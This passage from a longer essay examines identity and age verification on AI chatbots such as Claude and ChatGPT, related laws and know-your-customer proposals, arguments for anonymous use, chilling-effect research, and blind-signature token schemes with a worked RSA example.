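Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Applicants provide details about themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest that they have certain security controls in place, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Individuals can get only the lower, defensive level of access. Another version of the page, *Real-time cyber safeguards*, says that Anthropic has to retain data from everyone enrolled to watch for misuse, with an exception for some organisations. OpenAI's Daybreak approval likewise does not include zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of prompts. Verified users therefore give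 the provider a record of their sensitive work, linked to their identity, as well as a copy of their ID.

### Checks on suspicious accounts

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. It said users might see a request when they tried to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* opened with the broader claim that Claude users would soon need ID to use the service.

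Anthropic added Verification Data to its privacy policy on 8 July 2026, which CyberInsider interpreted as formalizing existing practice. Anthropic says the change applies to its Free, Pro and Max plans but not to its business plans or developer platform. Thariq Shihipar, a spokesperson, said the requirement would affect a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations but not banned. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported his explanation that the check lets these users appeal instead of losing access altogether.

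Shihipar's description leaves out the capability checks and routine checks that Anthropic lists on its help page. The two descriptions are compatible if suspicion triggers most requests for ID, but Anthropic does not say there how many users it asks or how often each reason applies.

Offering a flagged user an identity check is kinder than banning them immediately, but the check is good evidence only of whether they are allowed to use the service, and rather poor evidence of whether they have misused it. Suppose Anthropic flags a novelist for asking about poisons. Her passport proves that she is a real person and may show that the company has not banned her before, but it doesn't show whether she was researching a plot or planning to poison someone.

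Anthropic bars users in countries that the United States regards as adversaries, including China, Russia and North Korea. The Information's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reported that Chinese companies had been getting around the restriction and described ID checks as Anthropic's latest step against them. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week the checks began. He did not know whether the checks were the reason, and by the weekend he was using OpenAI's equivalent. A passport helps enforce the restriction but is imperfect, because it shows a person's nationality and not their location.

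OpenAI also reserves a general power to ask users for ID. In *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it tells users that it occasionally needs more information to confirm they are eligible for its services, and that it cannot make exceptions. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that OpenAI has also used Persona to check new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. A sanctioned person can avoid a match by typing a false name, which is presumably why OpenAI kept the option to ask for further verification.

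### Checks for age

OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company says its system considers signals such as the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* reports that the system also considers the age the user gave but can override it.

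If the system flags a user as possibly under 18, OpenAI keeps the account open but applies teen protections, which reduce content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and encouragement of extreme dieting. An adult flagged by mistake can have the protections removed by giving Persona a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

Age prediction lets most adults avoid showing a document, but it requires OpenAI to analyse their behaviour using a history of linked sessions, which privacy-minded users would try not to create. Where the option is available, users who object can verify their age by giving a photograph or an ID to another company, Persona, after which OpenAI stops running predictions on their account.

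A new user has no history for the system to study. A reader commenting on Biometric Update's article asked how many prompts the system would need to reach a reliable conclusion. OpenAI uses the more protective settings when it is unsure, so some adults may have a restricted service until the system recognises them as adults or they verify their age.

Anthropic has less room for compromise because it does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. Users confirm that they are adults when they register. If the company later detects signs that a user is a minor, it disables the account and emails a link to Yoti, a British age-verification company. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, users can pass by taking a selfie from which Yoti estimates their age, uploading a photo of an ID, or sharing proof from Yoti's own app that they are over 18. An adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor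 loses the whole service until they pass, rather than part of it as at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore has more reason to offer a check that people are willing to take.

### From the camera to the decision

Suppose Anthropic flags the account of Joan Petty, who registered under a false name, and asks her to verify her identity. She needs her physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and a phone with a camera. Persona, which runs the check, does not accept a scan, a screenshot or a digital licence. Some people have no acceptable document and cannot complete the check.

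Joan photographs the document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona's system turns the face in the selfie into a template, a set of measurements of its geometry, and compares it with the portrait on the document. A match suggests that the passport belongs to the person holding the phone, which a photograph of a genuine passport can't show on its own.

If the check fails because of glare or an expired card, Joan can try again within the same process. If she runs out of attempts, she can ask Anthropic for help through a form. Staff can open her record on Persona's platform to review an appeal. Even if she passes, Anthropic may still ban her if it decides that she has broken its rules, and she would have to appeal that decision separately.

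After the check, Anthropic can look up Joan's legal name in Persona's record without asking her phone company or bank, and connect it to any older conversations it still has under her user ID. She cannot limit the identification to what she writes afterward.

Anthropic says that Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic can view the records when it needs to but does not copy or store the images. Anthropic's privacy policy had left unclear which company keeps them. Anthropic also says it is the data controller, the company legally responsible for deciding how the data is used and how long it is kept, but its help page does not include how long that is.

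Anthropic's descriptions of how it may use the data also don't quite match. Near the top of the help page, the company promises to use verification data only to confirm who someone is and "not for any other purposes". Further down, it adds meeting its legal and safety obligations. The July privacy policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, lists Verification Data among the information Anthropic may use to investigate fraud, abuse and security problems. These uses are unsurprising for a company trying to stop abuse, but they go beyond confirming Joan's name, and she would have to read both documents to find them all.

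OpenAI makes firmer promises about its age checks. It says Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days of verification, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Users may cover the number on their ID before uploading it. But OpenAI doesn't need an exact date of birth to confirm that someone is over 18, and the date could help identify a person whose account has a false name.

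The forum post about OpenAI's organisation checks is much less reassuring. It quotes Persona's privacy policy, under which the company destroys face-scan data when verification is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona, depending on its customer's instructions. The poster concluded that Persona keeps the identity documents indefinitely. The poster also found developer documentation showing that Persona's customers can retrieve a person's government ID through an API, and took this to mean that OpenAI could do so.

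Some of these claims go further than the evidence. The passage from Persona's policy gives a time limit for face scans and none for documents, but that doesn't show that Persona keeps documents forever. The developer documentation describes what Persona's system can do for its customers and does not establish that OpenAI has ever retrieved anyone's passport. Customers can shorten the three-year maximum, so it is compatible with OpenAI's seven-day promise for age checks. But the author was right to be concerned about organisation checks, because that promise covers only age checks, and OpenAI's help page on organisation verification gives no deletion period or explanation of what the company can see.

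| Check | What the user provides | What the AI company says it can see | How long the images are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, identity | Physical ID, and a selfie if requested | Not stated on its help page | Not stated on its help page |
| OpenAI, age | Live selfie, ID or both | Date of birth or predicted age | Up to seven days after verification |
| Anthropic, identity | Physical ID, and sometimes a live selfie | Records held by Persona, when needed | Anthropic decides, but its help page gives no period |
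| Anthropic, age | Selfie, ID or proof from Yoti's app | Pass or fail | Yoti deletes them once it has checked the age |

Anthropic's age check gives the AI company the least information. With this kind of check, a provider can use a document to answer one question without receiving it. Users still have to trust Yoti to delete the document. Persona has had more trouble winning users' trust. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm led by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Discord dropped Persona in February 2026 after Discord users objected to the company's connection with Thiel. A separate security incident left some Persona files accessible online.

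The law protects users in some places, in addition to the companies' promises. Illinois allows penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation against companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under that law. In the European Union, companies often rely on explicit consent to process such data. A commenter on the forum post, who was not a lawyer, argued that developers do not consent freely if refusing a face scan means losing access to a model. The argument seems sound where a company offers no alternative, and it would be stronger for a flagged Claude user, who could lose their account by refusing.

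### Age-check laws that reach chatbots

Several governments now expect services to keep children away from some material, so providers do not choose all of these checks freely. The laws mostly do not specify how a service must establish a user's age, though an identity document may be the easiest proof to obtain.

Italy's data protection authority acted early, temporarily blocking ChatGPT in 2023, partly because OpenAI had no way to keep out young children. As a condition of lifting the block, the authority told OpenAI to plan an age-verification system that would exclude children under 13 and older minors without parental consent. It did not order OpenAI to record legal identities. OpenAI's current procedure is still more demanding in Italy than elsewhere, because Persona may ask Italian users for both a selfie and a government ID. The company does not explain the difference on its help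 page.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age assurance for services that provide pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the requirement covers generative AI tools that can produce pornography. The methods Ofcom accepts include matching a photo ID, estimating age from a face, and checking with a bank or mobile operator, so a provider can comply without seeing a passport. In Australia, industry codes that the online safety regulator registered in 2025 extended age checks from March 2026 to AI companion chatbots that could expose children to sexual material or encourage self-harm.

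Brazil's Law 15.211 of 2025 applies to digital services that children are likely to use, a description broad enough to include many chatbots. Services offering material unsuitable for minors must check age reliably and cannot rely on self-declaration, the one method that collects almost no data. This ban does not by itself require users to give their legal names.

California took a lighter approach with SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to an AI, take measures against sexually explicit content and remind them to take breaks. The law does not require operators to check every user's age. Another Californian law, AB 1043, is due to apply from January 2027. It requires the operating system to ask for the user's age during setup and send apps an age range, but does not require an ID. A parent who enters a child's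 age honestly can protect the child on many apps at once, but a teenager who sets up their own phone can lie about their age.

The proposed federal GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, went much further. It would require every chatbot user to have an account, and providers would have to verify each user's age with a government ID or another commercially reasonable method. It would also ban AI companions for minors. Providers would not have to record a legal name if another reliable method was available, but the account requirement would end the logged-out access that several chatbots offer.

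The difficulty with any age rule that covers a general chatbot is that a provider can identify children only by checking or assessing adults too. A rule limited to sexual content or companion services affects fewer adults than one that applies to everyone who opens a chatbot.

### Know-your-customer duties

Age laws do not deal with an adult who wants help with a cyberattack. For that problem, advocates of regulation often look to banks' know-your-customer rules. Banks establish a real identity for each account, work out what normal activity looks like for that customer, and examine higher-risk customers more closely. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton thinks Anthropic's cyber programme does much the same when it connects security work to a verified person, flags suspicious commands and reserves extra scrutiny for offensive work.

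The comparison with banking helps explain why an identity check alone achieves fairly little. A bank that knew its customers' names but never looked at their transactions would catch few money launderers. An AI provider that adopts the full banking model therefore has to monitor prompts as well as collect passports. Unusual behaviour is also harder to recognise in prompts than in bank transactions. A sudden payment of two million dollars from a shell company is unusual for a bookkeeper's account, but her sudden interest in toxins may come from reading detective novels.

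Janet Egan and Lennart Heim make perhaps the strongest case for a legal duty to verify customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They propose applying it to companies that rent out computing power, because training a highly capable model takes an enormous amount of it. The American government would set a threshold high enough to cover only customers developing the most capable models, and revise it as technology changes. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim also want the government to build the expertise to run the scheme and to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise take their business abroad.

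The argument for identity checks rests partly on a gap in export controls. The United States can stop a company from buying advanced chips, but it may still be able to rent them in a data centre. Renting is also easier to control once the provider knows who the customer is, because a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while an exported chip is hard to get back.

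A computing-power threshold is a better basis for a legal duty than a general suspicion of chatbot users, because it is measurable and very few people would reach it. However much Joan Petty talked to Claude, she would not be renting enough computing power to train a leading model. The scheme's narrowness is also its main limitation here, because it would identify people who might build a dangerous model but miss someone who misuses a model that another company has built.

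In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The identification requirement had no high computing threshold like Egan and Heim's. It would also have affected Americans to some extent, because companies have to ask customers who they are to tell which ones are foreign.

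Like Egan and Heim's proposal, a duty for chatbots could be narrow, requiring identification only for specified capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic already do roughly this for cybersecurity, so a law could draw on their experience and add the retention limits and appeals that their schemes lack. It would be difficult to find a threshold as clear as a quantity of computing power. "Offensive security work" is much harder to measure, and a cautious company facing fines would tend to interpret it broadly.

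### The objection that checks expand

Many opponents would accept an ID check for someone who wants help writing exploits, but they fear that the checks will spread to other uses. One developer who replied to the post on OpenAI's forum had gone through such checks only twice before, once for tax records and once for a large bank transfer. The developer thought the stakes justified both, but warned that the more people accept ID checks for basic services, the more companies will demand them.

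OpenAI's organisation checks give this worry some support. The company introduced them to reduce unsafe use of advanced models. The forum post is a complaint that developers soon needed them for the reasoning model o3, for summaries of its reasoning and for image generation, and later replies include complaints about GPT-5 models. It is hard to see why a summary of a model's reasoning would be dangerous in an unverified developer's hands, though it could help a competitor train its own model. OpenAI now says that it may ask for business or identity verification for certain "products, features, models, or programs", and it requires business verification for advertisers. Anthropic's page *Identity verification on Claude*, which earlier announced identity verification, has also added business verification since the spring.

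A provider can expand identity checks without breaking its earlier promises. Checking an advertiser's company registration is a sensible precaution against scams and need not involve anybody's passport. Models have also become more capable, so a company that applies the same standard of danger each year may honestly conclude that more of its products need a check. This is still a problem for people who want to remain unidentified, because more and more everyday use could require a check if ordinary models keep improving and the threshold stays the same.

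OpenAI's cyber programme may offer a way to slow the spread of identity checks. The company requires a check for users who want reduced safeguards and lets others use the same general models with the usual refusals. As long as those refusals work, providers can release more capable models without checking more users. If the refusals stop working, providers will be under pressure to identify everyone who uses the model, including people who only want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

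## The case for anonymous and pseudonymous use

A broad identification rule would apply to many people who only want ordinary help. Advocates of anonymous use think these people should not have to justify staying unidentified. They argue that anonymity protects the freedom to think and ask questions, that people ask fewer questions when they expect someone to trace them, and that a record harmless to most users could ruin a few.

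These arguments call for different degrees of protection. A pseudonymous account may be enough to hide a user's questions from an employer or a spouse. It offers much less protection against a government that can demand records from the chatbot provider and then from the phone company.

### The human-rights argument

The fullest legal argument for anonymity is in Kaye (2015), *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. David Kaye was then the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of expression, and his recommendations do not bind states. He relies mainly on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 168 states had joined by then.

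Article 19 gives everyone a right to hold opinions without interference and allows no exceptions to it. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. States may restrict this freedom only through clear, public law, and only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. The restriction must also be necessary and proportionate, so a state has to choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

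Kaye thinks anonymity supports both freedom of opinion and freedom of expression. People now form opinions partly by searching and browsing, and fear of exposure can stop them from looking. His argument seems to fit chatbots even better than search engines. A woman who spends an hour debating with Claude whether to leave her church is still making up her mind and has not published anything. If her conversation counts as forming an opinion, no state interest could justify interfering with it.

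Taken literally, this would mean a court could never order a provider to hand over a chat, even in a murder case. Yet Kaye himself accepts court-ordered decryption aimed at a particular person. A more workable reading is that states may never punish or harass people for what they think, but identity rules and demands for records have to pass the ordinary test.

A general real-name rule would be hard to justify even under that test. Kaye says a state must meet a very high burden to justify a restriction that affects many people who pose no threat. He concludes that blanket prohibitions fail the test, and that states should not require people to identify themselves to use online services. He also complains that governments had generally not shown when such restrictions were necessary, given that the police already had wiretaps, location tracking and ordinary surveillance. The legal argument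 therefore depends partly on whether registration reduces abuse, because a measure that achieves little can hardly be necessary.

The law is less settled than Kaye's recommendations suggest. The Covenant does not mention anonymity. Its drafters rejected a proposal to add the words "anonymity is not permitted", partly because authors might need protection and partly because the clause might have prevented the use of pen names. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the country's real-name law in 2012, and the US Supreme Court has consistently protected anonymous expression. The European Court of Human Rights allows more limits and upheld an Estonian law that made a media site liable for anonymous defamatory comments. A private question to a chatbot does not damage anyone's reputation the way a public comment can, so one common reason for tracing an author mostly does not apply.

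Kaye's argument also applies more directly to governments than to companies. He urges companies to permit anonymous communication but says he draws no conclusions about their responsibilities. His argument is therefore stronger against China's registration rules than against Anthropic checking a flagged account. Someone Anthropic turns away can try another provider, but would have no lawful alternative if the law required every provider to identify its users.

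More recent UN statements address AI directly. Irene Khan, who now holds the same post, issued a report in June 2026. According to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*, she warned that states were using digital identification systems, among other tools, in ways that may limit lawful expression. She also raised concerns about the control a few platforms and AI companies have over information. CADE's summary does not mention a right to use AI anonymously.

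According to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*, the Council acknowledges that AI can widen access to information but warns that, without adequate safeguards, profiling, facial recognition and behavioural prediction can undermine privacy and expression. This concern also applies to some alternatives to document checks, such as OpenAI's age prediction.

### Do people stop asking?

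A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences. In June 2013, newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) looked for a chilling effect by comparing traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords on a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data covered the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014.

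Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19 per cent. An average can fall simply because readership was already declining, so Penney also fitted a model that allows for existing trends:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{time} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{intervention} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{postslope} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the total number of views in month *t*, *β<sub>0</sub>* is the starting level and *β<sub>1</sub>* is the monthly trend before June 2013. *β<sub>2</sub>* is the sudden change in June, and *β<sub>3</sub>* is the change in the trend afterwards. The last term is the variation not explained by the others. Penney ran the same analysis on other articles that readers had less reason to avoid.

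| Wikipedia articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | Over 30% | Yes |
| The same articles without "Hamas" | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 that raised the most privacy concern | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

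Wikipedia as a whole lost readers that month, so Penney attributes only about 10 or 11 percentage points of the fall to something specific to the terrorism articles. Even that estimate depends on the comparison. Views of the domestic security articles fell by 19 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the most sensitive terrorism articles. Only one of the two drops was statistically significant, but that does not show that they differed from each other. When Penney corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the gap widened, with a drop of 25 per cent for the terrorism articles and 7 per cent for the domestic security articles. The results favour a chilling effect, but its estimated size varies a good deal with the method.

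The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Penney found that views began to decline month by month after June 2013, but this trend appeared only when the analysis excluded the "Hamas" article, whose readership rose sharply during two conflicts in Gaza. That article had more than 1.2 million views in July 2014, a year after the revelations, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. Many people evidently still looked up a sensitive subject when it was in the news.

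Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney takes this as a sign that monitoring would deter people. But the average is below the midpoint, so it suggests that some people, rather than most, would avoid these topics.

Other studies that Penney reviews found smaller or shorter effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent after the revelations. Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and use of Tor, found that people changed their behaviour at once but that the change soon faded. In a 2013 experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online changed people's behaviour, though they warned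 that their participants may have been unusually willing to conform.

Page views cannot show why a particular reader stayed away, or whether a student gave up on a topic or read about it on another website. Something else may also have changed that June. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that combined page-view data for mobile and desktop go back only to 2015. If the earlier counts missed phones, readers who switched from a laptop to a phone would look as if they had stopped reading. The comparison articles should have lost readers in the same way, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

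It is also unclear how far these findings apply to identity checks on chatbots. Snowden's revelations suddenly exposed secret government surveillance, whereas a user who shows a company a passport knows about the identity check from the start. Users may get used to the check, or may never open an account. A better test would randomly assign new users to register with either an ID or a random number, and compare what they asked. It would also have to count the people who left at the registration page, since they might be the most cautious.

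Ken Liu, of the anonymous chat project described earlier, said on Brave's podcast that people hold therapy sessions with AI that they would never have had with Google Search. Many of them presumably use accounts that could identify them. This is evidence against a widespread and obvious chilling effect, although people who decide not to type a question leave no record of that decision.

### The same record, different dangers

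A policy could do great harm to a few people even if most carried on as before. Suppose three users ask a chatbot how to hide their browsing from an internet provider. The first has read an article about advertising, the second is a gay man in a country that imprisons men for having sex with men, and the third belongs to a banned opposition group. The first would be mildly embarrassed if someone published her question, but the other two could go to prison if the police used theirs as leads.

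Kaye reports that the charges against Ethiopia's Zone 9 bloggers included suggestions that merely training in communication security was evidence of criminal behaviour. Under such a government, a chat about encryption could also become evidence. Kaye also argues that searching and communicating securely may be the only way many people can explore their religion, gender or sexuality.

In China, the danger comes partly from the number of services that use the same identity system. Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 reported that more than 80 apps, including WeChat and the shopping service Taobao, began testing the national network ID within days of the draft rules appearing in July 2024. They warned that the system would put human rights defenders at greater risk of reprisal. An activist might be willing to identify herself through a government ministry to use a shopping app, but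 not to use a chatbot that helps her write about a detained colleague.

Laws that restrict health care can create a similar danger in countries that otherwise protect speech. A woman who asks how late in pregnancy a certain pill works may be a nurse, a student or someone considering an abortion where it is illegal. An investigator who had her name and location could have a reason to find out why she asked.

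Offering anonymity only to people at risk would require them to disclose that they are at risk, which many of them need to hide. If they were the only people using an anonymous mode, choosing it would also draw attention to them. Kaye observes that the value of anonymity tools depends on their widespread adoption. People like Joan may gain little from anonymous access themselves, but their use of it makes people at risk harder to single out.

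### Questions that reveal the asker

The benefit of anonymity to these users would depend on what they write. Liu calls a question identity-bound if it is sensitive because of who asks it, and content-bound if its text reveals the asker.

Removing account details can hide the identity of a woman who asks a general question about the pill, because thousands of people could have asked it. If she adds her town, the date of her last period and her doctor's name, removing her account details will not hide her from anyone who can read the text. Similarly, a gay man can safely ask an anonymous service about the laws that affect him, but a long message about his relationship with a colleague may identify both of them.

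The activist has a harder problem because, if she distributes a leaflet that a chatbot polished, the police can compare it with the provider's records. An anonymous service may keep her name out of those records, but it cannot hide that someone used the chatbot on the leaflet.

Anonymity is most useful for short, factual questions and least useful for the long, personal conversations that many people have with chatbots. A pseudonymous account offers less protection than an anonymous one, because one revealing message can identify the person behind all the others. Users who need to share their own circumstances also need a provider that cannot read their messages, or at least deletes them quickly.

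### People who cannot identify themselves

Some people would give their names but cannot prove them in the required way. A refugee may have lost his passport, and a homeless woman may have had her driving licence stolen. A transgender user's document may show an old name and photograph, so she risks failing the face match or having to explain her medical history to a stranger.

Requiring a phone number also excludes some people. If a family shares one phone, someone else may be holding it when the confirmation code arrives, which is dangerous for a wife who wants advice about leaving her husband. Kaye reported in 2015 that nearly 50 African countries required SIM card registration or were introducing it. He warned that this especially undermined the anonymity of people who could get online only by phone.

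Anthropic bars users in China and Russia, where a dissident may need a foreign chatbot more than most people elsewhere do. Anonymous access could help that dissident get around the restriction, but it could equally help the Chinese companies that Anthropic is trying to exclude, and a provider that cannot tell them apart has to allow both or exclude both.

The exclusion of people who cannot prove their identity is a good argument against insisting on one kind of proof, but it supports anonymity less directly than the danger to dissidents does. A provider could include more of these people by accepting other documents or letting a charity vouch for a refugee. Neither change would help someone who is afraid to identify himself.

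### Does anonymity have to cover every capability?

Supporters of selective checks can accept much of this but argue that a right to anonymity need not cover everything an AI service can do. A person can read about explosives in a library without showing an ID, but may need a licence to buy them. Similarly, a provider could let people ask ordinary questions anonymously but require identification before helping someone write a working exploit. Kaye's test could allow this, since he accepts that a high risk of damage to a critical interest may justify limited intrusions on expression.

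Defenders of anonymity can answer that the library comparison works less well for a chatbot, because a single answer may both inform and give dangerous help. An explanation of how a toxin works is educational, but with enough detail it could become instructions. A provider worried about telling the two apart may demand ID for the whole subject. Whoever wants an ID check should therefore have to identify a specific capability and show that refusing the dangerous requests would not be enough.

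The check should also apply only to that capability. If a user could verify a separate account for the restricted work, she would not have to attach her name to older conversations about her health or politics.

With those limits, the reply is persuasive for exploit development, which few people need and which can do serious harm, but less so for some defensive work. Suppose a journalist suspects that her government has put spyware on her phone and wants a chatbot to help her analyse it. OpenAI reduces its refusals for malware analysis only after a user passes an identity check. The journalist may be willing to prove that her work is legitimate, but she has good reason not to create a record linking her name to the investigation.

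## The case for proving eligibility without revealing identity

OpenAI asks the journalist for identification because it wants to know whether her work is legitimate. A chatbot provider usually needs to know something simpler about an ordinary user, either whether she has paid or whether she is an adult. People who take the fourth position think a provider can reliably find out either without learning who she is.

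Phreeli (2025), an American mobile phone company that markets itself on privacy, argues that most services need personal data only to process payments. A customer could instead present a token proving that she has paid, is old enough or belongs to an organisation. A membership token might even help the journalist, if OpenAI let a press association vouch for its members.

### Sending prompts through someone else

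The simplest way to withhold a name from a provider is to use an anonymising proxy. The search company DuckDuckGo runs one called Duck.ai. When someone types a question there, DuckDuckGo removes their IP address and other identifying metadata, then forwards the prompt to OpenAI, Anthropic or another company that runs the model. The prompt appears to come from DuckDuckGo, but the company running the model normally has to read it, as DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* acknowledges.

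That company also receives the date, Joan's time zone and her preferred units of measurement, according to DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?*. DuckDuckGo guesses her region from her IP address, which it says it does not save. Joan can also choose to share her nearest city, but this setting is off by default. Her time zone does little to identify her, but her city combined with a question about a rare disease might help someone work out who she is.

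DuckDuckGo relies on contracts to control what the companies running the models do with prompts. Under its *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, these companies may not train on Duck.ai chats. They must delete chats once they no longer need them to produce an answer, and within 30 days, with limited exceptions for safety and legal compliance. A DuckDuckGo help page lists stricter terms for individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to zero data retention for text chats, with exceptions such as OpenAI holding a chat in short-term memory for up to an hour to save costs.

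In an ordinary text chat, DuckDuckGo's servers receive Joan's IP address and prompt together, and she cannot check that DuckDuckGo discards the address or that the other companies honour their contracts. DuckDuckGo also claims that if a prompt contains personal information, nobody can tell whether the person it describes submitted it. Anyone could type Joan's home address into Duck.ai, but an investigator who found her address, her salary and a draft of her resignation letter in one chat would be fairly sure she wrote it.

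Venice, another intermediary, claims more than a million users. It offers several levels of privacy, and under Venice's *Privacy* it does not store or log prompts and answers in normal use. It records users' email and IP addresses, according to its help page. Other companies supply the chips that run the models. Venice tells users that each of these companies can read a particular conversation but never learns the user's identity or sees their whole history.

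A user identified the weak point in this arrangement in *RSA Blind Signature Authorisations*, a suggestion on Venice's feedback site. When someone logs in to Venice, their browser receives a cookie and sends it with each chat request. Venice could use the cookie to link every prompt to an account, so users rely on its promise not to keep the prompts. The user proposed that Venice sign a token without seeing it, and later accept that token instead of the cookie.

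### How a blind signature works

A blind signature is a digital signature made on a message the signer cannot see. The cryptographer David Chaum, who introduced the idea in the 1980s, compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside. When the signer later sees the slip, she recognises her signature but cannot tell which envelope it came from.

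RSA, a widely used signature method, uses arithmetic on remainders. Suppose a company that sells chatbot access publishes the numbers *n* = 33 and *e* = 3 and keeps *d* = 7 secret. To sign a message, it raises the message to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3, dividing by 33 and confirming that the remainder is the original message.

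Joan wants a signed ticket whose serial number the company has never seen.

1. Her device picks a serial number, 2, and a random blinding factor, 5.
2. It multiplies 2 by 5³ to get 250. Dividing by 33 leaves 19, which it sends to the company with Joan's payment.
3. The company calculates 19⁷, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 13.
4. Joan's device removes the blinding factor. In this arithmetic, dividing by 5 means multiplying by 20, because 5 × 20 = 100 leaves a remainder of 1. So it multiplies 13 by 20 to get 260, which leaves 29.
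5. Joan later presents the serial number 2 with the signature 29. The company calculates 29³ and finds that it leaves a remainder of 2, so the ticket is genuine.

The company would also have got 29 if it had signed 2 directly. The method works because signing turns the blinding factor's cube back into the blinding factor itself, which Joan can then divide out. For a message *m* and a blinding factor *r*,

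$$(m r^e)^d \equiv m^d r^{ed} \equiv m^d r \pmod n$$

The company saw 19 when Joan paid and 2 when she used the ticket. It cannot match them, because another customer with the serial number 7 and the blinding factor 4 would also have sent 19. For every possible serial number, some blinding factor would produce 19, so even a complete record of the signing does not help the company link the ticket to Joan. The company keeps a list of used serial numbers, so Joan cannot use the same ticket twice.

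Numbers this small are not secure, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7. Real systems use keys hundreds of digits long. They also hash and pad the message, scrambling it into a fixed format before signing. Without that step, Joan could choose the signature 4, calculate that 4³ leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and present 31 as the serial number of a ticket she never bought.

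In Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services*, the unlinkability of these signatures has an exact definition, written as a game. A dishonest signer signs one message for each of two users. It then receives the two finished signatures and has to guess which user had which message. If *b* is the true answer and *b′* is the guess, the scheme is unlinkable when

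$$\Pr[b' = b] \leq \frac{1}{2} + \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

The last term is an advantage over a coin toss, and it becomes negligible with increasing *λ*, the security parameter that determines key size.

Mao and colleagues propose a variant for chatbots in which the user and the provider agree on a visible part of the message, such as an expiry date, while the rest stays hidden. A subscriber could make unlimited requests until the date on her token. Someone who pays by use would get tokens good for a set number of requests or a set amount of text. Mao and colleagues report that their signatures add very little computation or network traffic.

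The guarantee applies only among users whose tokens have the same visible part. If a provider stamped Joan's token with the exact second her subscription expired, it could probably recognise her each time she used the token. To protect her, the provider should give everyone who subscribes in March the same expiry date.

### Privacy Pass and the products that use it

Privacy Pass is a family of internet standards for tokens of this kind. Slides from the IETF (2022), the body that develops the standards, describe four roles. The client is the user's device, the attester checks some fact about the user, the issuer signs the token, and the origin is the website that accepts it. Separate organisations can take these roles, or one company can take all of them except the client. Combining them leaves the blind signature intact, but it lets one company see the user's IP address both when she gets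 the token and when she uses it.

Large consumer products already use blind RSA signatures. OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, lists Apple's relay service and Google One's VPN among the deployments in *Probe Security Without Identification*. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* notes that Privacy Pass has since moved towards a different mathematical construction with many of the same properties, though some new systems still use RSA. Blind signatures have made less progress as an alternative to showing ID or solving puzzles to prove that one is human. Privacy Guides' *Privacy Pass* (2025) describes several solutions based on them, some of which exist but have few users.

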